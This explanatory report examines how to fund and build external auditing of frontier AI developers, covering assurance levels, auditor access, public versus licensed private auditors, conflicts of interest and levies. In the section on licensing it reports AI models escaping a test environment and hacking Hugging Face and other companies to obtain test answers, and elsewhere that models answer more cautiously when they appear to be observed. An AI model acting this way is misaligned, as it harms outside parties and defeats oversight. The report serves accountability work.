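# Funding and building external auditing capacity for frontier AI

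## What auditing a frontier AI developer involves

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. In an external audit, an outside party with access to non-public information checks such a company's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard. Accountants do this for company finances, and other specialists do it for aircraft and food, but the practice barely exists for frontier AI.

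Demand for external auditing arrived in 2026. On 3 December, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) told the Trump administration that they would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). In September, California's governor signed two laws, one setting standards for private "independent verification organizations" and one creating a registry of evaluators. Nearly 30 countries also back a joint statement in favour of independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

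It is much less clear who will do the work. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom and campaigns for verification organisations, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. These groups mostly test models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that auditing as they define it did not yet exist, though a few early reviews came close.

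### How an audit differs from a test

People use the words loosely. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complained that auditing, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance often serve as synonyms, so that people who ask for one may get another. An example helps to separate them. Suppose a developer makes two claims: that its model's weights are safe from thieves, and that the model cannot help anyone make a bioweapon. (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model.)

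An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators would ask the model questions about pathogens and score its answers. The scores measure the model under those particular conditions, and they bear on the bioweapon claim but not on the weights. Red-teamers go further and try to trick the model into giving help that it normally refuses. Bogen notes that they may have quite different goals. Some want to discover harms that nobody foresaw, which calls for a wide range of testers who are free to choose their own approach, while others want to know whether a particular safeguard holds, which calls for specialists and a fixed protocol. Hired hackers can similarly attack the weight storage.

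The developer may also have internal auditors, employees who work at some distance from the product teams. They can see almost anything, but because they work for the company, Brundage and colleagues do not consider them independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. The developer can also publish more, so that anyone can look, but a careful company should keep some information private. A full account of how it guards its model weights would help a thief steal them, and developers already withhold details of how they think someone might misuse a model to build a weapon.

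An external audit is meant to give an independent outsider the kind of access that usually only insiders have. The auditor may draw on all the other activities, and then has to judge whether the combined evidence supports the claim. Brundage and colleagues divide the job into verifying what the company says and evaluating what it does against relevant standards. The evaluation matters because a company's claims can be too trivial to be worth checking, such as a claim to have "thought about safety" before a release.

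The two claims in the example also depend on each other. A filter on the public product may be what keeps the model from helping with a bioweapon, and a thief who has the weights can run the model without the filter. An evaluator who tested only the product could correctly report that it refuses dangerous requests, and readers could still misjudge the risk. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a sound finding about a part as a finding about the whole. In their other examples, a company runs an internal model with fewer restrictions than the one it showed the auditor, or changes a setting the week after the test. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

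Buck, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, argued on the forum LessWrong that generating facts and analysing evidence are different activities, probably with different skills, and found it odd that papers on AI auditing so often conflate them. On this view, the people who try to break into the weight storage and the people who judge the overall risk could work for different organisations. Brundage and colleagues partly accommodate this by having a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the result. The answer determines whether funders should build a few large audit firms or many narrow ones, with someone to read their reports.

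Buck also describes how, when an assessor examines private facts and publishes only a conclusion, the reader learns that things look fine but cannot see why. Auditors sell this kind of assessment, so the reader has to rely on the auditor's honesty and competence.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support. The costs below are their estimates, which they offer "with very high uncertainty".

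| Level | Length of audit | Rough cost | Readiness as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

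At AAL-1, the auditor queries several versions of one system and can switch off the filters that block dangerous questions. The company also provides an organisation chart, signed statements and interviews with a few key people. In the running example, the auditor could run its own private biology tests and report that, in three weeks of work, it found no sign that the system could reliably help someone make a weapon. The tests might miss a capability that takes skill to bring out. The auditor must rely mostly on the company's own account of how it protects the model weights. It can spot a glaring hole in the security paperwork but cannot tell whether anyone follows the paperwork. According to the paper, one of the first audits at this level was a review by the nonprofit METR of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

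An AAL-2 audit relies less on the company's statements and more on direct evidence. The auditor sees some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, records of past incidents and the company's unredacted safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe). It repeats some of the company's biology tests to check that the company ran them as described and didn't select only the favorable results. It checks that the model being tested is the one customers use. It asks security staff how they guard the weights in practice and compares their answers with the company's policy. The auditor still has to assume that the areas it sampled resemble the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving it, so it would miss a secret training run.

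At AAL-3, the auditor stays for years and may examine any system, process or decision. It has full access to every model, and it tracks the company's computing power so that a large undisclosed training run would leave some of that power unaccounted for. The bioweapon claim then covers models the public doesn't know about, and the auditor has itself verified every material part of the weight protection. It must still assume that its monitoring tools work and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

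AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company to cheat. Several teams with no shared dependencies work in parallel, make unannounced inspections, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. The idea comes from arms control, and its intended uses include checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. An evasion technique that no well-resourced designer had thought of, or an unknown flaw in long-studied cryptography, could still defeat the auditors.

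The paper recommends AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and calls for the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

The scale provides useful terms for describing audits, but it is still preliminary. Nobody has measured how much more an AAL-2 team catches than an AAL-1 team. Many of the authors work for organisations that assess AI companies or might later audit them, so the case for more auditing should be treated with some caution. The authors also concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. The December pledge, as CNA reports its wording, does not specify a level, so a few weeks of testing through an API, the interface through which outside software queries a model, might satisfy it.

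### What auditors need to see

Access to the model comes in three grades. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is complete and includes the ability to retrain the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that deeper access reduces false negatives, in which the evaluator misses a dangerous capability. More time and context can also reduce false positives, since evaluators can repeat tests and find their own mistakes. The paper defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives, whereas an AAL describes how far a reader can rely on the conclusion.

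Auditors need a company's documents, records and staff as well as its models, because testing a model doesn't reveal, for example, who holds the keys to the server room. The documents include security policies, safety cases and reports of internal tests. The records show what people actually did, and include logs of computing use, incident reports, board minutes and emails approving a release. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for roughly the same access as a company's own senior risk staff have, including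 access to physical spaces and the ability to talk privately with employees.

Auditors also need enough time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate a model before release, but it got four. NPR compared this with AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

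Developers have a security reason to limit auditors' access. An auditor who can reach the weights could leak them, so checking the first claim in the example makes it slightly less true. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported study, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and listed seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including model theft and credentials that still work after the job is over. Charnock and colleagues think that familiar precautions, such as accounts that expire automatically and reading rooms on company premises, can probably manage most of these risks. Newer tools would let an auditor run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one, so far only on small systems that no customer uses.

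### Six parts of auditing capacity

An audit system needs money, staff, methods, access, authority and quality control, and a shortage of any one can waste the others.

Money may be the easiest requirement to meet. On the estimates above, one AAL-2 audit of each of the six companies that made the December pledge would cost somewhat more than $6 million in total. That doesn't include the cost of training, research on methods and supervising the auditors. Who should pay is a separate problem, because an auditor who depends on a client's fees has a motive to please the client.

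Staff are harder to find. Chiodo says an audit team must include every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. The example alone requires biologists, security engineers and skilled interviewers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many of the experts also hold shares in the companies they would audit. Excluding all of them might leave too few.

More staff will not help much if the methods are weak. In August 2026, researchers at the nonprofit Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to work for AI companies. An auditor testing whether a model will help with bioweapons wants to know how it answers someone who does not appear to be testing it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field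 does not really know how to solve this problem.

Authority is the power to get an answer when the company would rather not give one. Evaluators mostly lack it because they work by invitation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". AAL-3 assumes the auditor can look anywhere, and a contract the company can decline to renew is a poor basis for that. The company can also reduce voluntary access just when an auditor starts to find problems.

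Auditors also need to be checked. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, or having a second auditor repeat a finished audit. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, doubts that licensing would be enough. He expects a marketplace of auditors to put speed and cost ahead of safety, and points out that the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgage securities before the 2008 crash were government-certified. If he is right, adding auditors without adding supervision could leave the public worse informed.

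### The evidence available

No study has yet tested an AI audit system directly. The first AAL-1 audits are recent, and too few companies build frontier models for researchers to audit a random half and compare the two groups. Researchers also can't tell from any single case whether an audit prevented a catastrophe, which is the outcome that matters most, and they have no agreed measure of audit quality to use instead.

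The evidence on how to build auditing capacity is therefore indirect. Arguments can show that a design creates weak incentives, but not how large the effect will be. The histories of financial auditing, aviation and other industries show how real systems performed under commercial pressure, but many things changed at once in each, and AI companies differ from banks and airlines. Field experiments with auditors and inspectors are the best guide to cause and effect, but their participants checked things far simpler than a frontier model.

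The records of the evaluators and government institutes that already test AI models bear more directly on the subject. They show what developers have allowed so far, mostly under voluntary arrangements. Practitioners can describe obstacles that no outsider would see, but they often have a stake in the remedy. Legal texts establish what an auditor may demand, but enforcing them depends on state capability, a government's ability to carry out its laws in practice. The most instructive cases of state capability come from weak states and from countries outside the West that have had to build regulators with few trained people and little money.

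## Should auditors be public bodies or private firms?

A government can audit AI developers itself, license private firms to do it, or supervise auditors that somebody else hires. It can choose differently for each part of an audit. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into devising the method, collecting the evidence and judging it.

Safeguards against biological weapons are hard to audit under any arrangement. To check the claim that a model can't help anyone make such a weapon, auditors need to know which steps usually defeat an amateur, because a model that explains only the easy steps adds little danger. If some of this knowledge is classified, the government that holds it can't publish it and may not want to share it with a private firm, let alone with the developer.

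### The case for public auditors

Stein and colleagues assume that independence matters more than speed when a mistake could hurt many outsiders and the evidence is sensitive. They add that public bodies can be the most independent auditors, employ staff with security clearances, and build up the necessary skills. If all of this is true, public bodies should do the most sensitive audits themselves.

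The argument draws on nine existing audit systems, nearly all American, including aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants and the audit of company accounts. Each system was scored on seven factors, using rough proxies for things that are hard to measure.

| Factor | How the authors measured it | What a high score favours |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of technical standards, and the share still in draft | Public auditors |
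| Possible harm to outsiders | Ratings in a national risk register | Public auditors |
| Cost of checking claims | How invasive the audit is | Public auditors |
| Sensitivity of the information | Government secrecy classifications | Public auditors |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index, which is high when a few firms dominate | Public auditors, who then have fewer audits to do |
| Public attention | Number of Google News results | Public auditors, because attention makes it easier to build up an agency |
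| Rarity of the skills | Salaries | Whoever has the specialists or can train them |

The paper derives a three-step procedure from this comparison. A policymaker first asks how critical the audit is, which depends mainly on the factors in the top four rows of the table. If it is critical, the auditor should be a public body or a private specialist appointed by one. The company may pick its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standard. The policymaker then asks who has the staff, skills and access for the job, or could acquire them efficiently. A public agency may be able to handle a few audits a year but not thousands. Finally, the policymaker matches the audit to the auditors whose strengths it needs.

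Because radio transmitters are numerous and do relatively little harm, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the regulator only checks the auditors. At nuclear plants, officials collect evidence on cybersecurity alongside the plant's own staff and then judge it themselves. Stein and colleagues favour an approach closer to the nuclear one for the most sensitive AI tests, with public bodies directly involved in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as those to national security. Under their proposal, private firms with public oversight could do most governance and security audits, as well as simple black-box tests.

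The biological audit scores high on almost every row. Under this plan, officials with clearances would write the questions, put them to a version of the model without its usual filters, and judge the answers. A private firm could separately check whether the developer follows its own risk-management procedures. The paper also suggests mixed teams of officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. That would help the officials understand the model, but the developer's staff couldn't see the classified questions, and their presence would weaken the independence that justified a public auditor.

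Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body auditing frontier AI in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen people on a single threat. Many would have to be technical specialists, who make up more than 70% of auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration. The staff would also need clearances, access to developers' models and premises, and a right to see private auditors' findings. Stein and colleagues suggest paying for this with a mix of public money and industry fees, and keeping a reserve of accredited outsiders for busy periods. Their headcount is a rough guess, based on scaling the staffing of other regulators to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and they admit that an industry's size may be a poor guide to how many audits it needs.

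They also say that they did not measure whether any of the nine systems works. They found public bodies more involved where the risks were more critical and the market more concentrated. They assume that a good match between auditor and audit makes the audit effective, which nine cases can't establish. A public body also achieves little if it lacks the money to do its job. Aviation is one of their examples of heavy public involvement, but Hadfield and Clark (2023) use it as a warning in *Regulatory Markets*, writing that the US aviation regulator's oversight was underfunded and inadequate before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

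The premise about independence is also doubtful. A public auditor doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract, but ministers who want the model for the army or fear falling behind a rival country could press the auditor to pass it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. In the biological case, outsiders would find the government's conclusions especially hard to challenge, because it could cite secrecy whenever anyone asked for the evidence.

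Hadfield and Clark argue that governments struggle to recruit top engineers and that public employees lack the incentives to invent new methods, though they offer little evidence for the second claim. The concern about skills is weaker for tests that depend on classified biology, because the government already has access to the people with the crucial knowledge. It would still need people who are good at getting answers out of a model, but it could probably borrow them.

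### Licensing private verifiers

Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, of Anthropic, argue that governments should decide the outcomes and let competing private regulators choose the methods. They see a "technical deficit" in government because legislators and regulators can't turn their goals into technical rules quickly enough. If industry writes the rules instead, they see a "democratic deficit," because unelected people decide how much risk the public should bear.

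Hadfield and Clark propose that the government license private regulators and require each company to hire one. For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. The private regulators would work out how to keep their clients below it, and might have the power to fine them. They would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they couldn't compete by being lenient, because each would have to show that it achieves the outcome the government set or lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope the resulting market will attract investors and engineers to the business of checking AI.

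Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, promotes a version of the idea that it calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which AI companies volunteer for verification and receive a mark of trust and more legal certainty in return. California's law on verification organisations takes a similar approach. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee. An IVO could examine unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

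Two incidents that came to light in July 2026 strengthened the case for an outside check. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Anthropic then went through its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. Freedman and Hadfield point out that no independent institution would have discovered these events if the companies had kept quiet. This is a good argument for giving outsiders access to the logs, but it doesn't settle whether those outsiders should be public or private, since government inspectors could read the logs too.

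The same article says that technical talent isn't what is missing, and names METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio among the organisations that already have much of the expertise. It also says that most such expertise is inside the AI companies, which is the more worrying claim for anyone who wants several rival verifiers soon. Clark works for a company the system would regulate, and Fathom's *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI* lists Hadfield as a senior adviser.

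A bigger difficulty is that the proposal needs an outcome the government can check. Officials can count car crashes, but they can't wait for biological attacks to happen before judging a verifier, and they would learn almost nothing about its quality from a year without one. The FRONTIER Act, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office summarises it, calls for enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but nobody knows how to measure whether they do.

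Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government would announce a date by which developers must hire a licensed red-teaming company, and an expert group would decide which companies get a licence. To qualify, a company would have to show that its testing justifies high confidence that a model doesn't make non-state attackers better at producing certain toxins, even if the attackers use the best techniques known. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, re-examine the licensed companies often, and replace general principles with measurements as they learned more.

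This is a sensible way to begin, but the government must still find people who can judge the latest red-teaming methods, so it now needs technical expertise to oversee the testing rather than to do it. The paper acknowledges that governments will still need their own experts, but expresses the hope that the problem will be smaller.

Private auditing is harder when tests depend on classified knowledge, because the government would have to share that knowledge with every competing verifier or let them test without it. If it cleared only one or two firms, little competition would remain. Hadfield and Clark also want verifiers to sell their services in many countries, but firms with foreign clients and licences are poorly suited to holding one country's weapons secrets.

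The market may be too small for private verifiers. The authors imagine a government that watches five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But only six companies made the December pledge to hire auditors, so a government with five or ten verifiers would have about as many organisations to watch as before. The verifiers would also depend heavily on each client. Even one that worked for all six, at equal fees, would get about 17% of its frontier auditing income from each. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields commonly treat 10% or 15% from a single client as a threat to independence. A verifier could reduce that share by taking on other work, but it would still have a strong incentive to keep each of the six.

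### Would competition lower standards?

Scholl's comparison with the credit rating agencies is based on incentives. A verifier that asks for more than the legal minimum makes its client spend more time and money, and the client can switch to another verifier. If the verifier is too lenient, the penalty may come years later and may be small compared with the business it would have lost by being strict. Customers won't necessarily correct this, since a disaster would also hurt people who never bought the product, and some customers may even see light checks as a sign that the developer is concentrating on features. Scholl adds that IVOs in Fathom's version can't impose a serious penalty without cutting off their own income.

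Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the FRONTIER Act, concedes part of this. He expects developers to avoid verifiers that are slow or charge more. He sees this as an incentive for verifiers to excel, and relies on the Department of Commerce to revoke the licences of those that do shoddy work. Fathom likewise stresses that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work doesn't hold up in practice.

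Hadfield and Clark give the best reply, which is that the rating agencies failed because they had no formal government oversight and were largely safe from lawsuits over their mistakes. The government had certified the agencies, as Scholl says, but a certificate is worth little if nobody inspects the holder's work. With real inspections, the licence would set a minimum standard of quality, and verifiers could compete only on how cheaply they met it. They would also have a reason to report rivals who cheated.

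This reply works if the government can measure a verifier's quality before anything goes wrong, which it could for many audits. But in the biological case, a failure in the field might mean an attack, so officials would have to test the verifier another way. They could have their own specialists attack a model that the verifier had already passed, much like the stress test Hadfield and Clark suggest for verifiers of drones. But the specialists would need the same clearances and skills as the verifier's staff, and with only about six developers to cover, they might as well do the original audit. Licensing looks better for work that is more common and less secret, such as checking whether a company follows its published safety policy.

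Scholl also considers assigning verifiers to companies at random. That would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, but he thinks it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the methods. A middle option is for a public body to appoint private auditors. Stein and colleagues distinguish these auditors from those the company selects, and expect them to do good work in order to be chosen again. The public body could give more audits to firms that catch what others miss, so firms would still compete, but for its approval instead of the developer's. However, public tendering is slow, and Stein and colleagues warn that many publicly appointed auditors currently have conflicts of interest, for example because they also sell consulting.

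### Supervising the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors overseen by a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies. They doubt that governments alone have the expertise, capacity and agility to do the audits. But they don't trust a market to keep private auditors honest, and they expect audits to turn into box-ticking if nobody inspects them. They argue that a hybrid oversight body could avoid both problems because it could pay more than the civil service does and still have legal power over auditors.

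The government would give final approval to the body's standards, which is meant to make them legitimate. The body would then accredit auditors, inspect their work, publish its analysis, and fine auditors or refer them for enforcement after serious violations. Inspections could include back-checks, in which a second auditor repeats the audit. Inspection meets Scholl's objection more directly than the threat of losing a licence after a disaster, because inspectors can catch a careless audit before a disaster happens. Inspectors would need signs of audit quality that auditors can't easily fake, which Brundage and colleagues leave to future research.

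In the biological case, the lead auditor could subcontract the classified tests to a government laboratory, since the paper lists government entities among the possible providers. The lead auditor would then have to take responsibility for a conclusion without seeing all the evidence behind it, unless some of its staff had clearances. Inspectors from the oversight body would face the same obstacle in trying to repeat the work.

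The obstacle is greater if the body is international. To prevent any one government from capturing it, Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments should be able to appoint and remove board members. They also want varied funding sources and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries. These protections are reasonable for most of the body's work, but the United States is unlikely to share secrets about biological weapons with an organisation whose board other governments help to choose. Each country might need its own cleared inspectors for work involving such secrets, and would then have to take other countries' findings largely on trust.

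Setting up such a body would also take time, since it needs new laws. The paper suggests that, in the meantime, customers, investors and insurers could press companies to accept credible audits, and funders could pay for reports on audit quality, published at least every quarter. Funders could start paying for these reports immediately, though a critical report has no legal force.

### Whether standards must come first

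An oversight body needs standards for judging auditors. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that AI changes too fast for fixed standards and that nobody will trust standards the industry writes for itself. They also think a poor audit can be worse than none, because it gives false comfort and can teach developers, or even models, how to pass. They therefore conclude that trustworthy audits require a standing board that keeps revising the standards publicly, with developers, auditors, regulators and the public all taking part.

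The premise about speed is strong. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and generate images. In early 2023, people used a program called AutoGPT to chain copies of a language model together and pursue plans with many steps. According to the paper, no internal audit had tested for this use. Biological risk can change even when the model stays the same, because a model that is harmless today could become dangerous when somebody releases better software for designing biological molecules.

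Manheim and colleagues distinguish standards for AI systems from standards for audits. Just as an accountant can do a good audit of an insolvent company, an AI auditor can do good work and report that a model would help someone build a weapon. Regulators then decide what to do about it. Elsewhere, though, Manheim and colleagues want standards groups to define tests that a model must pass before release. That would make the board they propose something close to a regulator, and they don't explain where it would get the authority. They leave its funding and structure to a later coalition of companies, auditors and governments, which would also decide whether the board should accredit auditors. Including the companies might reproduce the industry influence that the board is supposed to prevent.

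For the biological audit, an open board could decide who must do the testing and how hard they must try, though it could not write the classified questions. It could require auditors to report a dangerous failure even if the developer fixed it before release. Manheim and colleagues also want auditors' confidentiality agreements to be public, which would be especially useful here because readers who couldn't see the evidence would at least know what the auditors were forbidden to say.

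Audits probably shouldn't wait for the board. Stein and colleagues report that in aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and several other fields, public bodies first learned from continuing access to companies' information, then used that knowledge to write more standard guidelines. Over time, private auditors took over work that officials had done. A government that followed this path would start with a small team with security clearances testing models for biological risks, and the board could base its first standards on that team's experience. Private firms could take over the tests that became routine, while the classified ones might stay with the government permanently.

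## Ways to pay auditors

Evaluators of frontier AI currently rely on donations and on fees from the companies they test. The fees cause the most obvious problem. In Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

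### When leniency pays

A small model shows how strong the temptation can be. Suppose an auditor has found something bad and is deciding whether to leave it out of the report. Leaving it out raises the chance of keeping the client by *g*, and the client's future fees are worth *V*. Somebody catches the omission with probability *d*, and the auditor then loses *P* in fines and lost business. If the auditor cares only about money, leniency pays when

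*g* × *V* > *d* × *P*

Suppose an auditor has a 40% chance of keeping the client after an honest report and a 90% chance after a lenient one, so *g*, the increase from leniency, is 0.5. If the future fees are worth $10 million, leniency gains the auditor $5 million on average. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $50 million to make honesty more profitable.

These numbers are invented, but real penalties can be much too small. Scholl points out that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. A fine of that size wouldn't deter the auditor in the example even if detection were certain. Auditors can also lose their customers, as Arthur Andersen did after Enron collapsed, but Scholl says governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because they worry about having too few of them.

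A regulator could threaten to take away the auditor's licence. An auditor with six clients like the one in the example would then stand to lose $60 million in future fees, which is just enough to deter leniency. With four clients it would stand to lose only $40 million, and leniency would be profitable. Raising the chance of detection may be easier. If back-checks raised it from 10% to 50%, a penalty of a little over $10 million would be enough. But someone would have to pay for the back-checks, and the audited company has little reason to do so.

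The model does not account for professional honesty, which is unfair to many auditors. It also leaves out unconscious bias. Brundage and colleagues expect this to occur alongside deliberate bias, and a fine may do little to correct it.

An evaluator that charges nothing can face the same temptation, because it still needs the developer's permission to examine the next model. *V* is then the value of future access. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, can't address this kind of pressure and doesn't cover pending job offers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that assessors who used to work for AI companies may own shares in those companies that they can't sell yet.

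### What developers have arranged so far

In September 2026, Anthropic hired the consulting company Accenture to put evaluators inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic is paying Accenture directly but wants pooled or government funding in the long term (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). It had proposed such funding in a policy framework in June (The Tribune, *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*).

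Much of the $1 billion may go to things other than fees. But if a tenth of Anthropic's share became fees that depended on renewal, *V* would be $100 million. With the other numbers unchanged, the penalty for leniency would have to exceed $500 million.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators says they should not accept payment that depends on their findings, and that developers should not own or govern them or give them other significant business. These minimum conditions, as quoted in The Straits Times, don't rule out ordinary fees. An auditor paid the same fee whatever it finds may still be lenient with a client in the hope of a second contract.

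OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi approves of the choice but describes the engagements as short pilots. Transluce's lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. A further assessment by METR depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. OpenAI chose all four assessors and can decline to engage them again, though they may still turn out to be strict.

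One party can pay an auditor while another chooses it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank to undergo a review by an outside "skilled person". The bank always pays, but the regulator can appoint the reviewer itself, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. When it does, the bank doesn't decide who gets the next job, so changing who selects the auditor may matter more than changing who pays.

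### Who else could pay

| Source of money | Who selects the auditor | Who sets the fee | How stable the money is | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited company | The company | Company and auditor negotiate | Lasts while the company is satisfied | The company |
| Philanthropy | Donors, by choosing whom to support | Donors, through the size of grants | Depends on donors' wealth and interests | Donors, especially those with AI investments |
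| Government budget | A public agency | The agency, within its budget | Changes with politics | Ministers and lobbyists |
| Levy on developers | Whoever the law names | The law sets the levy, and the selecting body sets the fee | Good, but varies with what the levy is based on | Developers who lobby over the rate |
| Pooled fund | The fund's administrator | The administrator, after bids | Good if contributions are compulsory | Contributors or established auditors |
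| Insurers | The insurer | Insurer and auditor negotiate | Lasts while developers need cover | Developers, if they own the insurer |
| Business customers | Customers, if the developer agrees | Customers and auditor negotiate | Varies with sales | The largest customers, or the developer |

A country could use a levy to raise money and a pooled fund to hold and spend it.

### Donations and public money

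Philanthropy already supports much of the field. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it did not charge OpenAI for helping to investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. An evaluator funded by grants can report bad news without losing a fee. But Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support a large system.

Donors may also have conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the links between AI companies, members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and charities in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the work on AI risk. Billionaires invest in the companies and fund the charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move between all of them. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

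These links don't show that any evaluator has softened a finding, and Bak-Coleman says the problem is the structure rather than anyone's intentions. Some donors may want harsh reports because they fear a catastrophe. Still, a donor with $1 billion in a developer's shares would lose $10 million if a report lowered the share price by 1%, which could easily exceed the grant. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 lets donors keep such stakes undisclosed. Funders could publish their holdings without waiting for the standard to change.

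Donors also influence which dangers receive attention. Kalkar and colleagues warn of both ideological and industry capture, and criticize current verification plans for concentrating on catastrophes and neglecting more ordinary harms. A foundation concerned mainly with bioweapons is unlikely to pay for many audits of software that screens job applicants.

Government money avoids dependence on donors, but a new government can cut it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the body that supervises auditors from political shifts and funding restrictions. They also don't want taxpayers to pay for checking private products, since developers create the risks and profit from them. One compromise is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its research and review committees work independently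 of the sponsors and of each other.

### A levy on developers

A levy would make developers pay for audits without letting them choose the auditor. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, and the agency still decides whether a drug is safe.

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would have raised $17 million that quarter, or $68 million over a year at the same revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-3 audit costs several million dollars a year, so a levy on Anthropic alone could pay for the company's own audits with a lot left over. They also think that even a small levy could sometimes pay for a substantial expansion of auditing.

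However, revenue may be a poor basis for the levy. Anthropic's quarterly revenue a year earlier was $1.4 billion, so the same rate would have raised only $1.4 million. A company that trains a dangerous model before it has many customers would pay almost nothing. A levy on spending or a minimum fee for anyone training a model above a certain size would avoid this problem.

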